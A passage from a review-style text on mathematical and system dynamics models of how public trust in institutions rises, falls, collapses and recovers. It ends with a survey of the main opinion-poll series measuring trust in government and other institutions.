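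The event equation also predicts how fast different remedies work. In the example with a resting level of 0.25, the agency could raise that level to 0.40 by either halving its bad events or doubling its good ones. The time constant would be four years if it halved the bad events but two years if it doubled the good ones, because more news of any kind makes trust move faster. A modeler who finds it implausible that publicizing successes works twice as fast as preventing failures should not use this equation to compare the two.

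An easy mistake when choosing *l* and *g* is to use an experimental asymmetry ratio directly as *l*/*g*. At trust level T, a bad event removes *l*T and a good one adds *g*(1 − T), so an experimenter would measure a ratio of (*l*/*g*) × T/(1 − T). When trust is 0.6 and *l* and *g* are equal, this ratio is 1.5, which is the average in Slovic's data. To reproduce a measured ratio of 2 at that trust level, *l* should be only 1.33 times *g*.

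The other error is to use too long a time step. If *l* is 0.3 and four scandals break in a year, a model that advances one year at a time will remove 120% of the public's trust. If the model applies the scandals one after another, 24% of the trust remains.

### How a careful learner would react

Even someone with no negativity bias would often lose more trust from a failure than they gained from a success. Suppose a citizen thinks an agency handles each case well with some fixed but unknown probability. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution over the possible success rates. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like counts of successes and failures, and its mean, a/(a + b), is the citizen's trust.

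A citizen with no opinion starts at Beta(1,1), which has a mean of 0.5. After 18 successes and no failures, the belief is Beta(19,1) and trust, its mean, is 0.95. One more success would raise trust to 20/21, a gain of 0.002, while a failure would lower it to 19/21, a loss of 0.045. Each counts equally in Bayes' rule, but the failure changes trust 19 times as much because the citizen already expected a success.

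In general, if N is the sum of the two counts,

gain from a success = (1 − T) / (N + 1)

loss from a failure = T / (N + 1)

The ratio of loss to gain is T/(1 − T), which is 1.5 when trust is 0.6 and 1 when it is 0.5. Below 0.5, a success raises trust more than a failure lowers it. For example, a citizen at Beta(1,4), whose trust is 0.2, gains 0.133 from a success and loses 0.033 from a failure.

When *l* equals *g*, the event equation depends on the level of trust in the same way as the careful learner's update, with *g* in place of 1/(N + 1). The only difference is that N grows with every observation, so the careful learner reacts less and less, while *g* stays constant, as it would for a public that gradually forgets old cases. Setting *l* above *g* therefore adds the assumption that people count a failure as more than one observation.

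*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) makes that assumption explicit by adding one weight to the first count after a robot's success and a different weight to the second count after a failure. A failure with a weight of 3 lowers trust from 0.95 to 0.83, whereas a weight of 1 would lower it to 0.90. The extra weight also causes a lasting error, because a person who counts every failure three times will eventually treat an agency that succeeds in 90% of cases as if it succeeded in 75%. Such a weight is easiest to defend for dishonesty, because people assume that one dishonest act reveals more than one honest act, as Kim and colleagues argued.

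Some evidence suggests that the current level of trust affects how much it rises or falls. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) fits a model to people's trust in a robot that clears a table. People appeared to lose more trust after a failure when their trust was higher, and to gain more after a success when it was lower. Part of this could come from the rating scale, since a person who has already given the top rating can't go higher.

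In the studies of nuclear power and food additives, however, critics reacted more to bad news even though they had little trust left to lose. A modeler who divides the public into supporters and critics should therefore give each group its own *g* and *l*. If the groups differ only in their starting levels, the event equation will make the critics the easiest people to win over.

### Sudden drops and slow recovery

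Another approach separates scandals from everything else. Between scandals, trust moves toward a resting level with a single long time constant, and when a scandal breaks it loses a fixed fraction at once:

between scandals: dT/dt = (0.8 − T) / 10 years

at a scandal: T falls by 30%

If trust is 0.70 when the scandal breaks, it falls to 0.49, which is 0.31 below the resting level. Trust returns to 0.70 when that gap has shrunk to 0.10, which takes 10 × ln(0.31/0.10), or about 11 years.

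The weakness of this scandal equation is that trust heads back toward 0.8 whether or not the institution reforms, unless the modeler ties the resting level to the institution's conduct. The recovery time also depends heavily on the resting level, which nobody observes directly. The same loss takes 7 years to regain if the resting level is 0.90 and 24 years if it is 0.72. If the scandal exposes a lie, the resting level may also fall, as it did in Schweitzer and colleagues' game. If it falls below 0.70, trust will never return to its old value.

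Frequent scandals keep trust well below the resting level. If scandals occur at random, trust averages 0.62 over the long run when they come once every ten years on average, and 0.50 when they come once every five.

The drop should be a fraction of current trust rather than a fixed amount. With no recovery in between, four scandals that each remove 0.21 would take trust from 0.70 to −0.14, while four that each remove 30% of current trust would leave it at 0.17.

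The stochastic jump model of Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji, in *The Dynamics of Trust*, shows what can go wrong without a resting level or proportional drops. They model a game in which one player sends money to another, and their trust level of 0.5 means that the first player sends half of the money available. Their equation is

trust at time t = starting trust + drift × t + random noise + sum of all jumps so far

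In their scenario of declining trust, the starting level is 0.7, the drift is −0.02 per round, and jumps averaging −0.2 arrive at a rate of 0.8 per round. Expected trust therefore falls by 0.18 per round, reaching zero in about four rounds and −2.9 by the end of the twenty rounds they simulate. In their scenario of rising trust, the expected value passes 1 within six rounds, which would mean the player sends more money than is available. One of the paths they publish for an unpredictable partner also ends below −1. They don't fit the model to data.

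In Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji's model, the next change in trust has the same odds after a betrayal as after a kindness, because the processes they use have independent increments by their own definition. They describe the model as having a long memory of betrayals, but the effect of a betrayal lasts only because nothing in the equation removes it.

Their random timing is still worth using. If scandals arrive once every ten years on average, about one institution in seven will have none in twenty years, and about one in three will have three or more, even if all are equally well run. A modeler who simulates only the average path will miss these differences, and someone comparing two real institutions may mistake them for differences in quality.

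### A memory of past damage

In the equations so far, the public's entire history with an institution is contained in one number. Two institutions at 0.5 have the same future, even if one is new and the other was caught lying last year. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, add a second stock to tell them apart. It is a memory of damage, R, which runs from 0 for a clean record to 1 for a ruined one. Their equations, with their usual parameter values, are

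gain in a good period = 0.10 × s × (1 − T) × (1 − R)

loss in a bad period = 0.30 × s × T × (1 + 0.5D)

Here *s* is the size of the good or bad surprise, from 0 to 1, and D is how much one party depends on the other. A bad period also adds 0.60 × s × (1 − R) to the memory of damage, and about 3% of that memory fades each period.

Suppose trust is 0.80, the record is clean, and D is zero. One full-size violation lowers trust to 0.56 and raises R to 0.60. If the partner then behaves perfectly, the first good period adds 0.018 to trust, compared with 0.044 without the memory. Trust takes about 15 periods to return to 0.80, instead of the 8 it would take without the memory.

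In this equation, the factor (1 − R) only slows recovery, although Pant and Yu describe it as a ceiling. As long as R is below 1, good behavior keeps moving trust toward 1, and in the worked example trust reaches 0.95 after 35 periods. Their simulations are consistent with this, with a median recovery after 35 periods of 111% of the level before the violation. But in the same report they claim a maximum recovery of 54%, and they use a third formula, 1 − 0.6R, to graph a ceiling for the Renault–Nissan alliance.

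*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) gives a later version of the equation that does have a ceiling, 1 − R. It multiplies the gain by the distance between trust and this ceiling, and sets the gain to zero when trust is above it. After the same violation the ceiling starts at 0.40, so trust stays at 0.56 for 11 periods and returns to 0.80 only after about 47. Both equations fit the same description, but recovery takes three times as long with this one. The ceiling rises as the memory of the violation fades, so a modeler who wants the violation to limit trust permanently has to make part of R permanent.

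The surprise *s* also needs care. Pant and Yu pass conduct through a hyperbolic tangent, a curve that flattens out so that no single event has unlimited effect. A breach one unit below expectations has an *s* of 0.76, and a breach three units below has one of 0.995. A breach three times as large therefore reduces trust by only 1.3 times as much. This may suit a model of late deliveries between firms, but it would be a poor choice for modeling a regulator that might cover up a disaster.

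In the same 2025 report, Pant and Yu say that simulations of 78,125 parameter combinations confirmed a "negativity ratio" with a median of 3.0, in agreement with research on behavior. But they define this ratio as the loss rate divided by the gain rate, and both rates are inputs. They tried five evenly spaced gain rates from 0.05 to 0.15, and five loss rates exactly three times as large, from 0.15 to 0.45. The 25 possible pairs have a median ratio of exactly 3, a mean of 3.48 and a range from 1 to 9. The reported figures are the same, except that the mean is 3.47. They can be calculated from the chosen rates without running a simulation, so they are not evidence about how people behave.

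The report's finding that trust erodes 27% faster when one party depends heavily on the other has the same origin. The equation multiplies the loss by 1.4 when D is 0.8 and by 1.1 when D is 0.2, and 1.4 divided by 1.1 is about 1.27.

The case study of Renault and Nissan does not supply the missing evidence. Pant and Yu set the rates at 0.10 and 0.30 by scoring accounts of the alliance on a rubric, and they acknowledge that no measurements of trust existed to compare with the output. They argue that the resulting ratio of 3 is "independent corroboration" of the rates because it matches the median from their simulations and the research on behavior. The model scored 49 out of 60 points for matching the alliance's history, but some of those points were for trust eroding at least 1.5 times as fast as it builds, which the chosen rates all but guarantee. These problems don't rule out a second stock,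 but a modeler who adopts it should treat 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.03 as placeholders.

### Matching the equation to the question

The two-speed equation is suited to estimating how soon trust will follow a change in quality at services with regular performance figures, such as waiting times or error rates. It is a poor choice for comparing a volatile institution with a steady one, unless the modeler believes that volatility by itself reduces trust.

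The event equation is the natural choice for studying how the balance of good and bad news affects trust over the long run, because it can represent a change in press coverage directly as a change in *p* or *n*. A modeler should begin with *l* equal to *g* and raise *l* only if fitting the data requires it, because equal strengths already make a well-trusted institution lose more from a failure than it gains from a success. The Beta belief is better for a new institution that people are still getting to know, because each new event changes it less as experience accumulates.

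The scandal equation suits cases where scandals are rare and large and recovery takes decades, with random timing if the model covers many institutions. A second stock is worth adding when the question is about repeat offenders, or about why two institutions with equal trust respond differently to the same reform. It adds at least two rates: how much damage a violation leaves and how fast the memory of it fades. Many survey series will be too short to estimate both.

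Before running any of these models, a modeler should work out by hand where trust rests under ordinary conditions, how far one typical bad event lowers it, and how long it takes to recover. The asymmetry in a model's output can differ a lot from the asymmetry written into its equation. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the asymmetry depended on how often events occurred and on whether the robot could repair trust after a failure. Trust in that simulation was highest in the scenario where the robot was unreliable and performance was worst. Such a result may reflect something real about trust or a fault in the equation, and having done the calculation by hand makes it easier to tell which.

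If the institution's conduct and the supply of news stay steady, trust in each of these equations settles at the same level wherever it starts, so none of them produces a tipping point by itself. A modeler who believes that an institution can pass a point of no return has to add a feedback loop, such as one in which low trust worsens the institution's performance.

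## System dynamics models of trust in organizations and government

For more than twenty years, system dynamics modelers have included feedback loops between trust and behavior in models of business partners, public agencies and governments. They rarely had measurements of trust to test these models against, so the models are more useful as a source of structures to borrow than as evidence of how fast trust changes.

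### Trust that breeds temptation

Schwarz and Ewaldt's *Trust and Distrust in Long-Term Business Relationships* simulates two business partners who depend on each other's work and cannot leave. Each week for 208 weeks, both decide how much effort to make beyond the minimum and how well to reward the other's effort. Each partner's trust is a weighted average of two stocks, sentiment and experience, which both run from 0 to 2. Trust below 1 counts as distrust. Sentiment is short-run and rises when a reward exceeds what the partner expected. Experience is long-run and follows sentiment with a delay. A third stock, satisfaction, weighs the reward against the free time given up for it, and also affects the partner's effort. More trust leads to more effort, which earns a larger reward and so more trust, until the partners run out of free time.

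Gains and losses of trust have separate strengths, which depend on the partner's disposition. A trustful partner's trust rises more after a good surprise than it falls after an equally bad one, and the reverse is true for a distrustful partner. The asymmetry ratio therefore varies from person to person, which fits the surveys in which critics and supporters of an industry reacted differently to the same news.

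The equations also favor loss in two less obvious ways. They multiply a gain by the share of the scale that is still free, but a loss by the level of the stock itself. At the neutral value of 1, that share is 0.5 and the level is 1, so even a partner with equal strengths loses twice as much from a bad surprise as he gains from a good one. In addition, sentiment and experience fade with time only when they are above 1, so trust wears off and distrust does not. (The published equation for losses of experience also lacks the delay that slows gains, but its unbalanced brackets suggest a misprint, and anyone copying it should check.)

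The most original part of the model is a loop in which high trust leads to its own loss. After a long run of good experience, a partner becomes tempted to exploit the trust and replaces some good actions with violations. Each violation cancels the effect of several good actions, and a serious one can destroy all the accumulated trust. Something similar could happen to an institution if a trusting public stops checking on it and its staff become careless.

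The results depend heavily on the partners' initial trust. If both start with trust, it grows until it reaches its limits, and if both start with distrust, they end in much deeper distrust. If A starts at 1.2 and B at 0.8, A's steady effort leads B to trust A after about 70 weeks. If B starts with heavy distrust, B never comes to trust A, and A's trust falls for more than a year and doesn't fully recover. A can rescue this relationship by rewarding B more generously in the second and third years. B then comes to trust A after week 78, and both partners still trust each other a year after the extra rewards end.

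These runs don't establish a threshold between light and heavy distrust, though they seem to show one. Schwarz and Ewaldt gave the heavily distrustful B a more distrustful disposition as well as a lower start, so B's strengths of gain and loss also changed. To show a threshold, a modeler must change only the starting level. The run with extra rewards is better evidence because B's disposition stays the same. But trust was declining after the rewards stopped, and a longer run might have ended in distrust.

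The violations hardly affect these results either, because in five of the six scenarios neither partner can see the other's violations. In the other scenario, A can see B's violations and also gives the extra rewards. The first 80 weeks are the same as before, since B has little trust to exploit. B's violations then increase as B's trust grows, and both partners end with slightly less trust than when A couldn't see the violations.

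### Trust that follows knowledge

In the New York project, Luna-Reyes and colleagues made trust depend on knowledge. Their model has two parties, the State and a single Provider that stands for all the homeless shelters. Each party has one stock for what it knows about its own role in the project and one for what it knows about the other's role. Its trust in the other party equals its knowledge of the other's role. A party that trusts more shares more information, so the other party learns more about it and trusts it more in return. Trust also makes both parties more willing to work on the project, and they learn about each other by working.

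The modelers set the State's initial knowledge at 0.8 for its own role and 0.3 for the Provider's, and the Provider's initial knowledge at 0.1 for both roles. A university center ran the meetings, and the modelers rated its diagrams and other aids at 0.8 for qualities such as how concrete they were and how easily participants could change them. With these values, all four stocks of knowledge rise nearly to their maximum and the simulated project finishes in about 42 months, longer than the real one took.

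The modelers then varied what teams knew at the start. With the quality of meeting aids set at 0.8, teams always finished the project. Teams that knew their own roles well made fewer errors and started faster, but teams that began with knowledge of each other, and hence with trust, finished sooner. When the modelers lowered the quality of the aids to 0.6, only the teams that began with high trust finished. The others remained stuck because they did little work, saw little progress and learned almost nothing about each other.

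The model by Luna-Reyes and colleagues has no mechanism that reduces trust. They acknowledge this, and note that in reality trust may fall when people learn that a partner's words and deeds don't match. The failed projects in the model therefore show trust that never develops, rather than trust that people lose. A modeler could use the model's structure for a new agency that needs other bodies to cooperate, but not for an established agency facing a scandal.

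A companion model of the same project does allow trust to fall. In *Trust and Collaboration in Interagency Information Technology Projects*, Luna-Reyes gives the shelters a memory of 20 bad experiences and 5 good ones from earlier projects. Their trust in the state agency depends on this record and on a calculation of the project's risks and benefits, and the record counts for more as they get to know the agency. The shelters can also leave the project if they distrust the agency.

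This model weights good and bad experiences equally, but a feedback loop biases how shelters perceive them. Shelters with mostly good experiences tend to overlook bad ones, and vice versa. Giving critics a higher asymmetry ratio as well would count this confirmatory bias twice.

One of the six simulated scenarios shows how a short run can mislead. When the agency makes no attempt to act on the shelters' needs, their view of its trustworthiness declines, yet their trust in it grows until month 13 of a 15-month run. Lower trust forces the project team to spend more time recruiting shelters, and the team uses that time to reassure them that client data will stay confidential. This reduces the perceived risk enough to mask the effect of the agency's inaction. Shelters begin to leave only at the end, and Luna-Reyes had to lengthen the run to confirm that the feedback loops had reversed.

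### Conduct and outcomes

Both New York models concern parties that work together, whereas most citizens judge a government from a distance. *A Feedback Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government* (Martinez-Moyano and Samsa, 2008) ties trust to a government's behavior and confidence to its performance, meaning the outcomes. This "confidence" is close to Earle and Siegrist's and unlike Luhmann's. The theory also includes how people form perceptions, which depends on what they notice and remember and what they expected.

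The distinction between trust and confidence matters when good conduct has a bad result. Suppose a flood agency issues every warning on time, but a record storm still destroys many homes. In a simple model, trust follows conduct and confidence follows outcomes, and both start at 0.80 with a time constant of two years. If conduct stays at 0.80 and outcomes drop to 0.40 for a year, trust remains at 0.80 and confidence falls to 0.64. A survey question that mixes the two equally would give 0.72, and a modeler with only that number might conclude that people doubt the agency's honesty.

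Survey answers probably mix trust and confidence. Boskin, Kleiner and Whiton (2025), in *A Note on Factors Influencing Trust in Government*, estimate that inflation, unemployment and debt per person all reduce trust in government. Governments only partly control these outcomes. Capelos and Provost, in *Feel Confidence, Feel Trust*, treat trust and confidence as distinct ways of coping with uncertainty that people often conflate.

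A bad outcome may also lead people to look more closely at conduct. Powell and Onggo (2014), in *The Dynamics of Public Trust in a Business Organisation*, asked eight business consultants to map what drives public trust in companies. They thought that a failure of competence would prompt the public to examine the company's character, and that trust would not fall automatically but would suffer if people then doubted that character. A modeler could represent this by having bad outcomes raise the number of conduct-related events that reach the public. The consultants' view is only the opinion of a small group, though it agrees with the experiments in which dishonesty damaged trust more than incompetence did.

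Expectations are harder to handle because they change too. *An Action-Perception Theory of Trust and Confidence in Government*, a 2012 follow-up, counts changing expectations among the causes of shifts in trust and confidence. Suppose the public expects a passport office to process 80% of applications on time and it manages 60%. If people expect only 65% after some years, the shortfall has shrunk from 20 points to 5 even though the service has not improved. In a model where confidence depends on the shortfall, confidence would recover and the office would appear to have reformed. Plotting expectations next to confidence would show that expectations had fallen.

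### When each side copies the other

Government agencies also have to trust one another, and each can respond to the other's conduct. *Why Not Tit-for-Tat* (2018) models such partners, and its main motivation is environmental agreements between countries. In the model, trust is each side's expectation of the other's reliability, based on the other's past behavior and possibly biased. This trust can influence how reliably the side itself behaves. The main result is that a partner who wants to raise trust may have to act reliably even while the other does not.

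Suppose, for example, that two agencies each adjust their trust toward the other's reliability with a time constant of one year, and that each agency's reliability is 0.9 times its trust in the other. If both start with trust of 0.8, each finds the other slightly less reliable than expected, trusts it less and becomes less reliable in turn. Trust then halves about every seven years and approaches zero, even though each agency's reliability is never more than 10% below the other's trust in it. If the first agency instead keeps its reliability at 0.8 whatever the second does, the second's trust in the first settles at 0.8, and the first's trust in the second settles at 0.72. A professional norm or a legal duty could hold reliability steady like this.

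*Modelling trust evolution within small business lending relationships* (2018) uses a similar "trust spiral" for banks and the small firms that borrow from them. Spirals like these might also explain why trust between colleagues in an organization often clusters at a high and a low level, with few relationships in between. *The Dynamics of Trust: Path Dependence in Interpersonal Trust*, a 2023 system dynamics study from the Stevens Institute of Technology, reports this pattern. (Berahman and Eshaghi Gordji's paper has the same main title but is a separate work.) In the Stevens model, people's initial assessment of each other's trustworthiness strongly affects how trust develops, so the authors recommend that leaders concentrate on that assessment.

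Two clusters could form even if small early differences don't grow into large ones. Some pairs of colleagues may have more reason to trust each other, or more trusting dispositions, and would end up in the same cluster however much they trusted each other at first. The advice about first assessments holds only if the same pair could have ended up in either cluster.

### How modelers handled loss and checked their work

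The three models with the most detailed published accounts compare as follows.

| Model | What feeds trust | What trust changes | Is loss faster than gain? | How the modelers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz and Ewaldt | Rewards compared with expectations | Effort and the temptation to cheat | Varies with disposition, but the scale and fading favor loss | Rough agreement with the literature on trust |
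| Luna-Reyes and colleagues | Knowledge of the other party | Openness and willingness to work | Trust never falls | Sensitivity tests and discussions with people from the project |
| Luna-Reyes | Risks, benefits and past experience | Joining, leaving and learning | No extra weight on bad experiences | Rough agreement with events in the same project |

None of them was fitted to a series of trust measurements.

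Other models exist only as diagrams. Joyce and Winch, in *Building, and Losing, Consumer Trust in B2C e-Business*, draw customers' trust in online shops as a stock with three flows, which come from experience, understanding of the technology and problems that customers imagine. Each flow can run in either direction. This is convenient in a drawing, but a two-way flow with a single rate makes trust fall exactly as fast as it builds. A modeler who wants the speeds to differ should draw the inflow and outflow separately.

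Better data are starting to appear. In *The Dynamics of Trust and Trustworthiness Perceptions in a Government Agency*, Van Fossen, Bakare and colleagues (2025) surveyed 97 Florida residents every week about one agency. They still write that "little is known" about trust dynamics. Until modelers use such data, a simulation that resembles a real project shows only that its feedback loops could have produced the outcome, and other loops might have produced it equally well.

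### A threshold in one equation

Distrustful people avoid contact with an institution, as Slovic pointed out, and this alone can create a tipping point. In *Broken Trust in Government*, the Federation of American Scientists describes a version of this in public services, where people with less trust engage less with disaster response, benefits and public health, and these services then work less well for everyone else.

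The simplest case is one in which contact builds trust, but takes place only if both sides are willing. A resident has to trust the police enough to report a crime, for example, and the officers have to trust the resident enough to act on it. If trust is T on each side and each is willing with probability T, both are willing with probability T². Then

dT/dt = a T² (1 − T) − b T

The number *a* sets how fast contact builds trust, and *b* how fast trust drains away through fading memories and bad news. Apart from T = 0, trust is at rest where gains equal losses:

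T (1 − T) = b/a

If *a* is 1 per year and *b* is 0.16, gains and losses balance when trust is 0.8 or 0.2, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. At 0.2, however, any small disturbance grows. At 0.25, trust gains 0.047 a year and loses 0.040, so it rises. At 0.15, it gains 0.019 and loses 0.024, so it falls. Trust that starts above 0.2 therefore ends at 0.8, while trust that starts below 0.2 ends at zero.

Two similar shocks can therefore have opposite results. If a scandal lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.25, trust recovers to 0.7 in about 16 years. If the scandal lowers trust to 0.15, it keeps falling, to 0.05 in about the same time. The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first few years. After five years, trust is at 0.30 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

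A gradual change can have the same effect as a shock. T(1 − T) is never more than 0.25, so if b/a is above that, losses exceed gains at every level of trust and trust collapses. Just before this point, the institution may still look healthy. With a = 1, raising *b* from 0.16 to 0.24 lowers the resting level from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4, so the largest shock that trust can survive shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. Returning *b* to 0.16 after a collapse will not restore trust, because almost no contact is left to rebuild it.

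Not every reinforcing loop has a threshold, so a diagram of a loop between trust and contact is not enough to show that a tipping point exists. If contact needs trust on only one side, for example, the gain is aT(1 − T) instead of aT²(1 − T). With the same *a* and *b*, trust then settles at 0.84 from any starting level above zero.

The threshold can also disappear if some contact doesn't depend on trust. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Practical trust*, only 23% of Americans trust the federal government, but many who distrust it would still follow its guidance on everyday matters. People also have to file taxes and renew licenses. Suppose such contact adds 0.05 to T² in the equation, which is 5% of the contact that full trust would produce. Trust then rises from zero to 0.5 in about ten years and eventually reaches 0.82. Even 1% removes the threshold, though recovery takes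 many decades.

Trust in a tax office is therefore unlikely to collapse to zero, while collapse is more plausible for a community police program or a voluntary vaccination campaign. But the calculation assumes that contact builds trust. If an office treats people badly, compulsory contact gives them more reasons to distrust it, so a modeler should then let contact reduce trust as well as build it.

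### A network that panics

In this equation, trust can never fall by more than 16% of its current level per year, because *b* is 0.16 and nothing speeds up the losses. *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies* (da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet, 2014) provides another mechanism, which a sudden collapse needs. Its example is the 2008 financial crisis, when banks stopped lending to each other within weeks although the economy's factories and workers had not changed.

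Each member of their network, such as a bank, has a level of perceived trustworthiness, which is trust in the sense used here. It has three parts:

perceived trustworthiness = the member's own quality + support from its partners + panic factor × any recent fall

The last part is zero when trustworthiness has recently risen, so the panic factor amplifies only declines. Members form links more readily when average trust in the network is high and when the two parties have similar levels of trust. A member that loses partners looks less trustworthy and so loses even more.

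For a wide range of settings, the network can be either densely connected with high trust or nearly empty with low trust, depending on where it starts. In one simulation of 100 members with a high panic factor, the network keeps switching between these two states. Trust and links build up slowly and steadily, then disappear abruptly when a few links happen to break and others follow. In large networks, such spontaneous collapses are extremely rare, and a change in outside conditions is needed to cause one.

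In the model by da Gama Batista and colleagues, trust also collapses and recovers at different levels of member quality. They slowly lowered the average quality of the members, on a scale where a dense network starts at 1, and the network fell apart at about −1. When they raised quality again, the network stayed empty until quality reached about 0. Physicists call this hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. An institution in this position would have to become better than it was just before the collapse to regain the trust it had then.

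The panic factor is a one-way feedback loop in which one fall in trust helps to cause the next. It is easy to confuse with an asymmetry ratio, which also makes bad news count for more, but does so by multiplying the effect of an outside event, such as a scandal. The network can have two stable states without the panic factor, but for some settings the empty state exists only when the panic factor is large enough.

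The model is a demonstration, and da Gama Batista and colleagues leave fitting it to data for later work. Partners in a lending network can also see each other withdrawing, which lets panic spread. Most people don't know whether their neighbors have stopped using the library, so a panic factor makes sense only where withdrawals are visible, as in a bank run or a public boycott.

### Telling the two kinds of collapse apart

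A model without feedback can also produce a steep fall in trust if bad events weigh heavily and many arrive at once. In the event equation, suppose *l* is three times *g*, there are 12 good events for every bad one, and the gains *gp* are 0.64 a year and the losses *ln* are 0.16. Trust then settles at 0.8, as in the threshold equation. Now suppose losses in both models run at ten times their usual strength for two years and then return to normal.

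In the event equation, trust falls to 0.29 and is back at 0.75 about three years after the bad news ends. In the threshold equation, it falls to 0.04 and continues toward zero. The first thing to check is therefore whether trust recovers after conditions return to normal. If it does, a run of heavily weighted bad news is enough to explain the fall. If it doesn't, there may be a feedback loop, or people may have discovered a lie that lowered the resting level of trust, as in Schweitzer and colleagues' game.

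The clearest way to test the loop's role in a model is to remove it by holding contact at its level before the shock, then run the simulation again. In the threshold equation, this means replacing T² with 0.64. After a shock that lowers trust to 0.15, trust then returns to 0.75 in about three years instead of collapsing, so the loss of contact must have caused the collapse. The modeler can also keep the loop and give good and bad events equal weight. If trust still collapses after the same shock, the asymmetry was not necessary for the collapse.

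Both may be necessary, because a higher weight on bad events raises *b*. Suppose *b* comes entirely from bad events and is 0.16 when the public gives good and bad events equal weight. If bad events count 1.5 times as much, *b* is 0.24 and trust can hold steady at 0.6. If they count 1.6 times as much, *b* is 0.256 and trust collapses from any level. The experiments can't distinguish a ratio of 1.5 from one of 1.6, so a modeler whose system is this close to the threshold should report both outcomes.

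Nobody can cut the loop in a real institution, but there may be records of its intermediate step, people's contact with the institution. If falling contact caused the collapse, visits, applications or crime reports should drop after trust first falls and before it falls further. Lost contact cannot explain the collapse if people kept using the service at the same rate while their trust fell.

Recovery from small setbacks can also help distinguish the two equations. In the threshold equation, raising *b* from 0.16 to 0.24 lengthens the time constant for this recovery from about 2 years to about 8. In the event equation, the same increase in losses shortens it slightly, from 1.25 years to 1.14. An institution that takes longer and longer to recover from small setbacks may therefore be approaching a threshold, even if its average level of trust has hardly moved.

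## Survey series that measure institutional trust

Most measurements of trust in institutions come from opinion polls, and a modeler can choose among several long-running series. Pollsters word their questions differently, offer different answer choices and reach different people, so two polls about much the same institution in the same year can be more than 20 points apart. The choice of series affects a model's starting values and sometimes the direction of the trend it has to reproduce.

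### The main series

The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, first asked in 1958 how often people can "trust the government in Washington to do what is right". The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit, continues the series by combining ANES results with its own polls and those of Gallup and several news organizations. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) gives the latest reading, from September 2025, in which 2% of Americans answered "just about always" and 15% "most of the time". Pollsters usually add the two and report 17%. The US National Science Foundation has been ANES's main funder, and the Pew Charitable Trusts fund most of Pew's work. The early readings are sparse, with none between 1958 and 1964, so the series can't show how fast trust moved in those years.

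Gallup, a polling company that pays for this survey itself, has asked Americans since 1973 whether they have "a great deal, quite a lot, some, or very little" confidence in each of a list of institutions. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, the share choosing one of the top two answers ranged from 67% for small business to 9% for Congress. The margin of error is 4 points, so a change of 4 or 5 points from one year to the next may be only sampling noise.

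The General Social Survey, which the National Science Foundation funds, has asked Americans since 1973 about their confidence in "the people running" various institutions. They can answer "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any". Someone who respects the Supreme Court but dislikes the current justices might give a low rating, so the question measures trust in leaders better than trust in institutions. The survey usually takes place every two years, which is too seldom to catch the effect of a short-lived scandal.

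The World Values Survey covers the most countries. National research teams, which mostly raise their own money, ask people whether they have a great deal of confidence in each institution, quite a lot, not very much or none at all. *A Crisis of Political Trust?*, by Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, uses 269 of its national surveys from 96 countries between 1981 and 2019. This average of fewer than three surveys per country is enough to compare levels of trust between countries but not to estimate how fast trust changes.

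The European Commission pays for the Eurobarometer, a twice-yearly survey of whether people in all 27 EU countries "tend to trust" or "tend not to trust" various institutions, including the Commission itself. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) covered 26,415 people in March and April 2026, a little under 1,000 per country on average. Of those interviewed face to face in spring 2025, 36% tended to trust their national government, 37% their parliament and 52% the EU (European Commission, 2025). With only two answers, the question cannot detect a decline from strong to mild trust, because a person whose trust has weakened in this way will still answer "tend to trust".

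The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has people rate their trust from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). In the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), an average of 40% rated their national government at 6 or higher in 2025, while 43% rated it at 4 or lower. The survey began in 22 member countries in 2021 and has run every two years since. By 2025 it covered 33, but not the United States. In most countries it uses online quota samples, which recruit people until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and sex. The usual margin of error doesn't strictly apply to such samples, and they tend to miss people who are rarely online. Member governments fund the OECD, and their officials suggest changes to how it presents the results.

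Edelman, a public relations firm, publishes its Trust Barometer every January. Edelman (2026) asks people to rate on a 9-point scale how much they trust each institution "to do what is right", and counts the top four points as trust. Its Trust Index, which averages the results for business, government, media and nongovernmental organizations, is 47 for the United States and 38 for Japan. The firm advises companies on their reputations, which is a reason to check elsewhere, though not to dismiss, its 2026 finding that the public considers business more competent and more ethical than the other three. In Gallup's June poll, 67% of Americans had confidence in small business and 17% in big business, so a rating of "business" depends on which kind people have in mind.

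| Series | Earliest trust data | Frequency | Countries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANES and Pew | 1958 | About yearly in recent years | US | Vary by pollster |
| Gallup confidence | 1973 | Yearly | US | Telephone |
| General Social Survey | 1973 | Usually every two years | US | In person, partly online since 2021 |
| World Values Survey | 1981 | Waves several years apart | 96 by 2019 | Mostly in person |
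| Eurobarometer | 1985 | Twice a year | EU members and some others | Mostly in person |
| Edelman | 2001 | Yearly | 28 | Online |
| OECD | 2021 | Every two years | 33 members and 5 candidates | Mostly online |

Gallup's series is usually the best starting point for modeling trust in a single US institution because it is yearly, names the institution and includes the full distribution of answers. The Eurobarometer has the most frequent readings of trust in European governments.

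### Six decades of decline, with interruptions

In the ANES and Pew series, trust in the US government was 77% in 1964. It fell to 53% by 1972 and to 36% by 1974, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, and to about a quarter by 1980. Trust then recovered substantially twice, rising in the ANES readings alone from 25% in 1980 to 44% in 1984, and from 22% in 1994 to 44% in 2000. According to Bell, trust has not been above 30% since 2007.

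Gallup's average across institutions has also declined, from 48% in 1979 (MinistryWatch, 2026) to 27% in 2026. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* describes this as a series of steep drops, most followed by a partial recovery, with each low point lower than the last. This pattern could reflect slow gain and fast loss, but it would look much the same if trust rose and fell at equal speeds around a declining resting level.

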